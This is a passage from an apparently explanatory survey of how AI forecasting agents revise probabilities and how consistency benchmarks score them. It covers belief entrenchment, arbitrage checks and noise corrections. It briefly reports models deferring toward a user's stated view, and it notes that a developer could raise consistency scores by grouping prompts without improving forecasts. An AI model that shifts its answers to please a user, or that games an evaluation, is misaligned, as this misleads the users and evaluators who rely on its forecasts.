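Some of this stability is harmless. If a model picks one of two options with a probability of 0.90 every time, two independent picks will differ 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of the time. Repeating a visible answer avoids these pointless switches. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, which is more worrying. The answer came from the same model, with the same knowledge of cities, so treating it as new support counts that knowledge twice.

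Kumaran and colleagues found that the models also gave more weight to disagreement, relative to agreement, than Bayes' rule justifies. Suppose a model is 0.80 confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and hears from an adviser that is right 70% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, the odds become 4 × 3/7, and confidence should fall to 0.63. If the adviser agrees, the odds become 4 × 7/3, and confidence should rise to 0.90. Even a model that followed Bayes' rule would therefore change its confidence more after disagreement in this example.

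This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. The models were told that the adviser was trained on exactly the same dataset, so they might reasonably doubt this. If two models are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. If they make many of the same mistakes and disagree on only a tenth of questions, an answer they agree on is right about 78% of the time. In both cases, when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A model could therefore be justified in giving agreement less weight, though Kumaran and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the models did so for this reason.

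Kumaran and colleagues report the same general pattern in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Showing a model its earlier answer makes it revise less, while opposition makes it revise too much, so the two biases can partly cancel out. An evaluator who saw a reasonable average response might miss both.

The source of an opinion can also matter. Atwell and colleagues gave models evidence with no opinion attached, then added that an unnamed person, or the user, expected a certain outcome. The extra movement toward the user's view measures deference. Deference often made models less consistent with their own probabilities, but it could make a model more consistent if that model normally moves too little. If a treaty system's own figures imply 0.70 but it would normally answer 0.60, pressure from an optimistic user could push it to 0.70. The answer would then pass a consistency check even though deference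 produced it.

### Writing down a belief at every step

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that searches for evidence and rewrites a short statement of its belief at each step, up to ten times per forecast. The statement contains a probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. For comparison, Murphy ran an agent that kept its full search history but never wrote such a statement.

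Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Higher scores are better, and always answering 0.50 scores 50. The test used about 400 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half about data such as share prices. The table shows how much the written belief changed the index.

| Model | Market questions | All questions (95% interval) |
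|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.34 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.06 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.62 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) |

On the market questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain corresponds to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Murphy used more recent models than the entrenchment and news experiments did, but tested whether a written belief improves the final forecast. The agents could still have revised too much or too little along the way.

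Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 didn't benefit. With a written belief, separate runs of the two Gemini models gave closer forecasts on market questions (the standard deviation fell from about 0.10 to 0.03), but GPT-5.4's runs did not. All the agents could see a market price or crowd forecast for these questions, so the Gemini models may have stayed closer to that figure once they had to restate a probability at every step. Murphy raises another possibility, that a written list of open questions leads to better searches.

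In a smaller test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy deleted all the history except the latest belief and search result. The index was 2.40 points higher than with the full history, with an interval from −0.17 to 4.36. This doesn't establish an improvement, but it makes a large loss unlikely. The agent kept its summary of the evidence as well as its probability, so the test doesn't show that the probability alone would have been enough.

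One of Murphy's examples shows why a steady series of beliefs isn't always desirable. In one run, a model forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025 started at 0.50. It dropped to 0.05 after finding that attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 0.65 after reading about the US president's order to rename the gulf, and stayed there through several inconclusive searches. As it submitted its forecast, it connected two earlier findings, that the site used fixed map images and that someone would have to edit them by hand, and lowered its probability to 0.28.

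The website didn't make the change in time. The squared changes, including the last step to 0, add up to 0.78, compared with an expected 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 0.50. That excess is too small to reject a single series. The final revision improved the forecast, although it followed no new search result. The average of all five runs was 0.57.

Murphy also tried to make the agent follow Bayes' rule explicitly. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. The program added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second. It then raised this ratio to a power, 0.35 in the best version, to avoid counting overlapping evidence in full, and used the result to update the odds.

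For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 8.5 ÷ 3.5, or 2.43. Multiplying the odds by the full ratio would move a probability from 0.40 to 0.62. Raising the ratio to the power of 0.35 reduces the multiplier to 1.36, so the new probability is only 0.48.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index. The original agent, which just wrote a new probability after reading the same evidence, did better, scoring 70.4. Murphy chose the power using those same questions, which should have favored the explicit method. The original agent had an advantage too, because its own beliefs had guided the searches. Still, the result shows that correct arithmetic does little to ensure accurate forecasts when the ratings it uses are poor.

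### Carrying a belief from one date to the next

A written belief might be more useful when an agent returns to a question after days or weeks. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents based on the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. One agent kept a notebook of its current belief, evidence and unresolved questions, while the other started afresh each time.

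There is no sign that the earlier beliefs in the notebook improved later forecasts. On Forecast-Dojo, a benchmark of 230 events, the agent's Brier score was 0.630 with the notebook and 0.626 without it. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the scores were 0.545 and 0.528. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than the Brier scores given so far.) The margins of error overlap heavily, so the notebook may do no harm.

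Ye and colleagues suggest that their training method was responsible for this result. It rewarded each forecast separately, so the agent got no credit for writing notes that would help it later. A different reward could produce a better notebook. The agent without a notebook could also search all the news up to each new date, including older articles, so it may have had little need for its earlier opinion.

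Training on several dates per event improved the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo to 0.626, from 0.668 for an agent trained on one date per event. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event. The reward depended on the outcome and the format of the answer, and the agent that started afresh was not rewarded for agreeing with its earlier forecasts. It also saw almost four times as many combinations of event and date in training, which may account for part of the gain.

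Other kinds of memory seem more useful. In *ForecastCompass*, Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents lessons from resolved questions. For a question about an app's download ranking, an agent might learn to look at the app's recent movement and pay less attention to its general popularity. The agents also received advice about how confident to be when evidence was missing or conflicting.

This memory gave the best average accuracy and calibration of any usable method on both benchmarks, with both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents were learning to forecast from cases whose answers were known. A probability recorded in a notebook can't provide that kind of feedback until its question is resolved.

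### Fewer false revisions

A developer could try to make an agent's forecasts steadier by making it more cautious about repeated news. Chen and Cheng (2026) tested this in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* with 24 sets of artificial six-round cases. A frozen language model extracted claims from reports, and a fixed formula updated a probability about the state of the world. One version gave two reports their usual weight even if both came from the same source, while another counted each relevant source only once.

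When the reports repeated a single source, counting that source once instead of counting both reports reduced false updates from 27.1% to 2.4%. But it also reduced the number of lasting changes detected from 22 of 24 to none. If the treaty system used such a rule and only one news agency covered the committee, it would ignore that agency's repeated mistakes, but it might also never accept a correct report that the committee had approved the treaty.

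The cautious version also had drawbacks when the sources were independent. False updates fell from 23.6% to 19.4%, but the program detected 22 lasting changes instead of 24, and its Brier score worsened from 0.220 to 0.254. Chen and Cheng gave the program correct labels for every source, which a real agent would have to work out for itself. Even with these labels, an evaluator who counted only false updates would have chosen the cautious version, although its forecasts were less accurate.

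## Benchmarks that score AI forecasters on consistency

Chen and Cheng could tell that their cautious program was less accurate because they had written the cases and knew the answers. Anyone choosing between real forecasting systems has to wait to learn the outcomes. The Good Judgment Project, a well-known human forecasting tournament, resolved only about 500 questions in four years, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an analysis by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts.

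Pastcasting shortens the wait for outcomes by having an agent forecast events that have already happened, using a frozen copy of the web from before they did. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes FutureSearch's 1,907-question pastcasting benchmark. But pastcasting fails for ten-year questions, because the agent would have to forecast from ten years ago and its training data covers the whole decade. Detecting small differences between agents also takes many questions, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. With 1,430 questions, FutureSearch couldn't distinguish between the agents it ranked second to fifth. An evaluator can calculate a consistency score as soon as the agent answers, whatever the questions' deadlines.

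In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied how to evaluate a model that is better than its judges by checking whether its answers are consistent. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, an evaluator knows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. They found that GPT-4 forecast some sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible. They also found rare but large failures in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain boards, which makes no difference to the game, changed its estimated winning chances by up to 69%.

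### Turning an inconsistency into a profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built an automated benchmark from this idea. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write more from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into sets of related questions. For example, it might add a question about event A not happening to one about A happening, or combine questions about A and B into one about both happening. To avoid absurd combinations, a model rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship. Paleka and colleagues then put every question to each forecaster separately.

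Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of check. To score them on a common scale, they calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee from each set of answers. If prices never changed, the trader could repeat a winning bet without limit, so they imagine a market maker that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives ln(q/p) if the claim turns out true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it turns out false, where a negative amount is a loss.

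Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader betting against these forecasts moves both prices from 0.60 to 0.50.

| | Party A wins | Party B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Price of A moved from 0.60 to 0.50 | −0.182 | +0.223 |
| Price of B moved from 0.60 to 0.50 | +0.223 | −0.182 |
| Total | +0.041 | +0.041 |

No other prices guarantee the trader a larger profit, so the forecaster's arbitrage score is 0.041. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if it scores 0.01 or more, which is about the score for giving an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its opposite also add up to a total that is off by 0.10, but they score 0.057, because calling something almost impossible is a much stronger statement than calling it 50% likely.

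One of the checks, called expected evidence, requires the probability of A to equal its average over B and not-B:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

The treaty system's Monday figures pass because its 0.40 for ratification equals this average. If the system gave ratification 0.50 in a separate conversation that day, it would fail. The formula resembles the martingale property, but all four numbers are Monday's answers, so it doesn't test how the system's credences change over time.

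### Does consistency track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average arbitrage score with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get one answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
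| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on P(A and B) did best by this measure, and the expected-evidence check was nearly useless. One reason may be that many pairs of events are barely related. In one set, A is the space industry earning over $1 trillion in a year and B is the Democrats winning the House of Representatives. A forecaster can pass the expected-evidence check by giving the same probability for A alone, A given B, and A given not B, however poor that probability is.

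Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, which compares each inconsistency with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities from a limited number of simulations. With this measure, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66, and the correlation for expected evidence rose to 0.77 on forecasting-site questions but only 0.06 on news questions. The evidence comes from about a dozen forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Better models also tend to do better across tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined arbitrage score was only slightly more informative about forecasting accuracy than MMLU results were.

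Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in newer models. They measure the guaranteed profit per unit staked at fixed prices, which would be 0.10 for the two parties at 60%. Across their fifteen models, average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rank correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.91. Profit clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and the Brier score only 32. Evaluators hope for this sharper separation, but all the questions were about stock returns, and some models' training data may have covered the test period.

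### FutureSearch's measure

FutureSearch looks for conflicts that break no rule of probability. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These figures are formally consistent, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is a 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% chance that Austria is among its targets. A sensible correction would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

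A language model makes such repairs across an agent's whole set of forecasts, and FutureSearch measures how far the forecasts move. FutureSearch tested nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions from BTF-3. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed 0.96 percentage points of change per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score separated 22.

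The repairs lowered all nine agents' Brier scores, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of these improvements were statistically significant. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* explains that most questions had no related questions to compare, so the model left their forecasts unchanged. The forecasts it did change improved by an average of 0.0048. Less consistent agents generally improved more.

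These results are promising, but the reviewing model's own forecasting ability could explain part of them. If it moved each answer toward what it considered likely, it would move bad forecasts further than good ones. The number of points moved would then correlate with accuracy even if no two answers conflicted. FutureSearch replies convincingly that noticing the problem with Austria takes no forecasting talent, but deciding how far to lower the 7% does take some. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model review each question alone.

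The reviewing model also makes mistakes. In eight cases its reasoning reached one number but it recorded another, and FutureSearch corrected these by hand or script before the analysis. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result because it built the benchmark and sells forecasts that include the repair step. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) treats outside tournaments as the authoritative test, because the company can't grade its own work there.

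### Why a repair can spoil a good forecast

Two mathematical results suggest that making inconsistent forecasts consistent should improve their scores. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set gets a better total score whatever happens. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows that with the Brier score, the nearest consistent set always does better in this way.

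*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the limits of such a repair. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. A win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability can't consistently be higher than the first. The nearest consistent answer is 0.45 for both. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors.

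| Result | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| No win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Win by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Win by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The total improves in every row, as the theorem requires, but a single forecast can still get worse. Suppose the right probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30. The repair improves the second forecast from 0.50 to 0.45, but it also changes the first, which was already correct. Someone who only wanted to know whether the candidate would win by 1% now has a worse answer. We can't tell from the numbers alone which forecast to trust.

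This may help explain a disappointing result in Paleka and colleagues' study. They generated related questions for each original question, adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers until the trader could no longer profit, and kept only the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not become reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

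Yuan, Alur and colleagues instead trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and then revise them. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. In those original forecasts, the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by about 0.22 (root-mean-square error), which casts doubt on FutureSearch's claim that frontier agents rarely fail simple consistency checks outright.

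The researchers also tested their method with parts removed and compared it with simpler methods. Negative figures are improvements, and the last column covers sets of probabilities that should sum to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of one question, no related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
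| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Simple average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The full method offers the best combination of accuracy and consistency, but its accuracy hardly depends on the consistency penalty or even on the related questions. Most of the gain disappears when the model can't read the reasoning. GPT-5.1 made its answers perfectly consistent but less accurate. So in this experiment, consistency and accuracy improved together mainly because the trained model used the evidence better, and forcing the numbers to agree contributed little.

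### Passing the checks without forecasting well

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, including the one on expected evidence. It fails the check on P(A and B), with an arbitrage score of 0.069, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A forecaster can't pass this check just by keeping its answers near 50%, which may partly explain why the check tracked accuracy so well.

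Extreme confidence can also produce consistency. Dragonevskiy found that a model with 7 billion parameters had almost no measurable inconsistency on questions where it was almost completely confident. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a model against a simulated trader that profited from its inconsistencies, and half the training runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration to the training objective solved this problem, but this requires some questions with known answers.

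Consistency scores also depend on how the evaluator asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency by asking all fourteen questions about a stock in one prompt. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to separate prompts increased the inconsistency. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. A developer could therefore improve a system's score by grouping questions, without improving its forecasts, so evaluators should compare systems only under the same procedure.

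### What a comparison across time would need

Nearly all of these scores compare answers that a forecaster gave on the same information. FutureSearch's measure is a partial exception, because the reviewing model goes through questions in order of forecast date and can compare a later answer with earlier ones. It must then judge whether news explains the difference.

Paleka and colleagues didn't include a separate check for Bayesian updates, reasoning that their checks on conditional probabilities already cover it. Those checks can show that Monday's 0.70 for ratification, given approval, fits with Monday's other answers, but not what the system will answer on Friday. An evaluator could put both days' answers into the same formulas, but the result would mean something different. If the treaty system moves from 0.40 to 0.70 as planned, the check for two wordings of one question gives an arbitrage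 score of 0.095, more than twice the score for the two parties at 60%, but no trader could have locked in that profit on Monday without knowing how the committee would vote.

To compare a system's answers fairly, an evaluator needs to know when it gave each one and what it had read by then. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that records both. It schedules each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the event's closing time, so an event closing in 64 days gets forecasts 64, 32 and 16 days before closing, and so on. Each time, a search model collects news sources and current market prices, and every forecaster receives the same collection, so an evaluator can see exactly what changed in the material between forecasts. But the forecasters give only a probability and their reasons, so the record doesn't include what they would have said earlier about news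 that came later.

To check consistency over time, a benchmark also needs a conditional probability that the system stated in advance. Suppose that on Monday the treaty system gave ratification a probability of 0.70 conditional on approval, and on Friday it gives 0.55. If the log shows that approval was the only relevant news, both numbers are probabilities of ratification given the same information. The check for two wordings then applies, and it gives a score of 0.024, which is above the 0.01 limit. The score measures how far the system departed from its plan, but it doesn't show which number is better.

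If the log also contains a party's announcement that it will oppose the treaty, Monday's 0.70 is no longer the right comparison. No system can state a conditional probability for every combination of news in advance. Once the news arrives, an evaluator can instead ask, as Atwell and colleagues did, how likely it would have been if parliament were going to ratify and if it weren't. But the system might choose these likelihoods to justify an answer it has already given. *LEAP* (2026) reduces this risk by using isolated model calls to estimate a starting probability and a likelihood for each piece of evidence. A fixed formula then calculates the forecast and how much it would change without each piece. Because the formula produces the forecast, testing whether the model updates consistently by itself would require a separate answer from the model.

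*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) makes that kind of comparison. For pairs of competing claims, it correlates the change in a model's log odds with the change that the model's own likelihoods imply. A high correlation shows that the model updates more on stronger evidence, but not that it updates enough. In the treaty example, approval should multiply the odds of ratification by 3.5, raising the probability from 0.40 to 0.70. A system that always changed its log odds by half the right amount would reach only 0.555, yet its correlation would be 1. To check whether a system followed its plan, an evaluator also has to compare the sizes of the changes.

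The most complete records come from artificial tasks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* gives a model starting probabilities for several invented classes of protein and lets it choose experiments to identify a sample. The researchers log every result and calculate what a Bayesian would believe after the same experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler tasks and stayed consistent over more than ten results, and with code they closely approximated the answers in harder ones. Such models can therefore carry out a long series of updates when given the probabilities. Forecasting the treaty also requires them to judge how likely each piece of news was, and two careful forecasters might disagree about that.

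The evaluator also has to know whether the system could see its earlier answer. FutureSearch's forecasting product draws on a customer's earlier forecasts by default, according to its documentation, *World Modeling*. FutureSearch advises customers to switch this feature off when they run the same question several times, because it pulls later answers toward earlier ones. If the feature is on, Friday's answer might match Monday's plan only because the system had read Monday's forecast. Switching it off lets the evaluator repeat Friday's question and find out how much of the gap between 0.55 and 0.70 is readout noise.

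## Correct revisions that cross-time checks mark as errors

Readout noise is one harmless reason why Friday's answer may differ from Monday's plan. Some other harmless causes push a system's answers in one direction so regularly that a test on its log will report a fault. The simplest of these involves no new information.

### Quiet months before a deadline

Suppose a system gives a 0.50 probability that a volcano will erupt within a year, and the risk is the same every month. The chance of twelve quiet months is 0.50, so the chance of six is the square root of 0.50, or 0.71. After six quiet months, the probability of an eruption in the remaining six is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The system should therefore lower its probability from 0.50 to 0.29, even though nobody has reported anything. A check that requires the same answer whenever there is no news would mark this revision as an error.

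The fall is consistent with the martingale property. In January the system assigns a 0.29 chance to an eruption by the end of June, which would raise its probability to 1, and a 0.71 chance to six quiet months, which would lower it to 0.29. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.50, the system's probability in January.

An evaluator can still create a false alarm by leaving out questions that have already resolved. Suppose half the questions start at 0.80 and half at 0.20. If half the time passes without the event, the correct probabilities are 0.553 and 0.106. The high probabilities have fallen by 0.247 and the low ones by 0.094, so a line fitted to the revisions has a slope of about −0.25, which looks like strong overreaction. If the evaluator includes the events that have already happened, at probability 1, the average revision in both groups is zero.

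Keeping only the events that did happen is just as misleading. According to *ForesightFlow* (2026), without informative news the probability in a deadline market should never rise until the event occurs, when it jumps to 1. An event that happens late therefore follows a long decline. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examined Polymarket prediction markets that had resolved yes. It measured how far the price had moved toward 1 just before the event became public, as a share of the whole move from the opening price to 1. The median was negative in all six groups, as if traders had bet against what was about to happen.

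Nechepurenko then subtracted the decline that passing time alone should cause. For formal regulatory decisions since 2024, the median score went from −0.21 to −0.02, so time seemed to explain nearly all of the decline. For regulatory announcements, it stayed at about −0.8. The idea is sound, but these figures are unreliable. Nechepurenko could calculate the score for only 88 of 12,708 markets, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when measured at slightly different times. The printed formula is also wrong. For the volcano, it gives an expected price that rises from 0 in January to 0.50 by December instead of falling.

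Even the correct formula for a constant risk doesn't suit every question. *Decay Functions* gives the example of a 70% chance of a last-minute deal on the debt ceiling by December. That figure should stay close to 70% through November and collapse only if December passes without a deal.

The correct revision also depends on how uncertain the risk itself is. If the volcano's 0.50 reflects an even chance that the yearly risk is 0.80 or 0.20, then after six quiet months the lower risk is twice as likely as the higher one, and the correct probability falls to 0.25 instead of 0.29.

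The evaluator can ask at the outset for a probability for each of several deadlines, which avoids guessing how the probability is spread over time. If the system gives 0.29 for an eruption by the end of June and 0.50 by the end of December, its figures imply a probability of (0.50 − 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.29), or about 0.30, if there has been no eruption by the end of June. For the debt ceiling, it might give 0.02 and 0.70, which imply about 0.69.

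Another remedy is to move the deadline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* describes questions about the next six months whose window moves forward every month. If the risk is constant, the right answer to a rolling question about the volcano would be 0.29 each time, so a change would need an explanation other than the approaching deadline. But each month's question is a new claim, so the martingale property doesn't apply to the series.

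### How noise imitates overreaction

A system with readout noise can appear to overreact even if its credences never change. Suppose its credence is 0.80 on half its questions and 0.20 on the rest, and each answer is either 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low, with equal chance. An answer of 0.90 must come from a credence of 0.80, so the next answer to that question will average 0.80. Likewise, the next answer after a 0.10 will average 0.20. The most extreme answers therefore move back toward the middle on average, as they would if the system had overreacted.

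To see the size of the effect, write each answer as a credence p plus an error e. The earlier answer is p₁ + e₁, and the revision is

(p₂ − p₁) + e₂ − e₁.

The error e₁ raises the earlier answer and lowers the revision by the same amount, which creates a negative relationship between them. If the errors have variance σ² and the credences vary across questions with variance V, a system with the martingale property will have an expected slope of about

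−σ² ÷ (V + σ²).

In the example, σ² is 0.01 and V is 0.09, so the slope is −0.10. The movement test has the same problem. The squared difference between two independent errors averages 2σ², so noise adds an average of 0.02 to the movement at each revision. The noise also lowers the measured uncertainty by the same amount at both dates, so the fall in uncertainty doesn't change.

Augenblick and Rabin derived the 2σ² term for the movement test, but used it only to judge how much noise would explain their results. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) also derived the effect on the slope and corrections for both tests.

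Their correction for the slope needs three successive answers. Instead of comparing the latest revision with the answer just before it, the evaluator compares it with the answer before that, whose error e₀ has no part in the revision. The corrected slope is

Cov(third answer − second answer, first answer) ÷ Cov(second answer, first answer),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose the system's credences stay at 0.80 and 0.20 for the first two answers and then move to 0.74 and 0.26, a true slope of −0.2. With the same noise as before, the uncorrected test gives −0.28. The corrected one gives −0.018 ÷ 0.09 = −0.2.

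For the movement test, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from the answers themselves. An upward error in the second answer makes the first revision too high and the next one too low, so noise tends to give successive revisions opposite signs. If the system has the martingale property, the product of two successive revisions averages −σ². Multiplying that average by −2 gives the 2σ² to subtract.

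Akke and colleagues tried both corrections on an artificial agent that calculated exact probabilities by Bayes' rule, so its true slope and excess movement were zero. The agent had to find a hidden combination of components, and after each guess it received a noisy count of how many were right. The researchers added as much readout noise as they had estimated for real language models and ran 300 searches.

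| Test | Uncorrected | Expected from noise alone | Corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.0352 | −0.0397 | +0.0021 (−0.0029 to +0.0068) |
| Excess movement | +0.0241 | +0.0250 | −0.0013 (−0.0041 to +0.0015) |

Without the corrections, both tests would have convicted a perfect reasoner of overreacting.

The corrections assume that errors at different dates are independent. If Friday's run can read Monday's answer, it may repeat Monday's error, and the corrected slope can still be wrong. The movement correction can also hide a real fault. If a system overreacts on Tuesday and reverses the change on Wednesday, the two revisions have opposite signs, and the method subtracts them as noise.

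### Overreaction that remained

With the corrections in place, Akke and colleagues still found that language models overreact. They gave five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search tasks in chemistry and biology. In one, a model had to find the best base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction by proposing ten batches of experiments, seeing the results of each before choosing the next. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning behind each batch and estimated the first model's credence that each option belonged to the best combination.

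Across more than 13,000 pieces of reasoning from six searches, the corrected slope was negative and the corrected excess movement was positive at every stage. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

A wrong starting belief could explain part of that first move. A model that has learned from the literature that a certain ligand usually works well should revise its estimate sharply when that ligand fails. But overreaction was similar when the researchers removed all the chemistry from the searches and gave the options names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so mistaken chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

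The judge is a bigger worry. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs it reported were clearly overconfident, and they couldn't tell whether the judge or the models were responsible. As a check, they inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and got the same result. This check is weaker than it appears, because a good experimenter changes what it tests to learn more. A model that tries one ligand on Monday and another on Tuesday may not have changed its opinion of either.

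Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to "context-stickiness", a tendency to choose experiments close to those already in the prompt. When they removed past results from the prompt and let two models consult a statistical tool instead, the models explored more uncertain options. This is good evidence that having past results in the prompt narrows the search. But Akke and colleagues report no slopes for this condition, so the link to overreaction is a plausible guess.

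The result is consistent with the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because their models reasoned without new data, while these models got new data at every step.

Noise cannot always explain excess movement. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the movement test to 2,456 Americans who had estimated the chances that their best job offer in the next four months would fall into each of six wage ranges. The movement in their estimates was 5.2 times the fall in their uncertainty. Noise alone could produce this only if respondents' first estimates differed from their true beliefs by a total of 116 percentage points across the six ranges, out of a possible 200.

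Brown and Chan also point out that only errors in the earlier answer bias the result of a single revision. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore repeat the earlier question. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the error variance from 0.01 to 0.001, which shrinks the false slope in the example from −0.10 to about −0.01.

Rounding has a less predictable effect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding a perfect forecaster's probabilities to the nearest 5% hardly changed the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, while rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09. In other simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% either lowered the ratio slightly or raised it to 1.05. An evaluator should ask for more finely graded probabilities where possible.

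A noisy system may be a poor product even if it passes the corrected tests. A user who asks once gets a credence that includes the noise, which adds σ² to the expected Brier score, or 0.01 in the example. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that very large random changes may be a fault worth detecting.

### A system that learns it was overconfident

Suppose a system says 0.9 on a large group of questions, and 70% of the events happen. It learns from this record and lowers its 0.9 answers to 0.7 on similar questions that are still open. Anyone who knew about the correction could predict each revision. If the system's answers of 0.1 have the same fault and rise to 0.3, the slope of the revisions against the earlier answers is −0.4 ÷ 0.8 = −0.5, far worse than any slope that noise produced above.

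But the revised answers are better, because their expected Brier score is lower. At 0.9, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. At 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

| | Keeps 0.9 | Lowers it to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement between the two answers | 0 | 0.04 |
| Movement from second answer to outcome | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Total movement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score of second answer | 0.25 | 0.21 |

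If the evaluator compares only the two answers, the system that kept its first answer passes and the one that learned fails. If the evaluator also includes the outcomes, the system that kept its answer fails too, because its total movement of 0.25 is well above 0.09, the uncertainty of an answer of 0.9. But both systems have the same total movement, so even the full movement test scores the system that corrected its answer no better than the one that didn't.

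Brown and Chan give a similar example. A forecaster starts at 0.7 when the right probability is 0.5, and then learns the outcome. Over many such cases, movement averages 0.29 and the fall in uncertainty averages 0.21, although every update is correct. The tests can't distinguish a bad starting point from a bad response to evidence because, as Molavi stresses, they assume that the forecaster was right about what evidence to expect.

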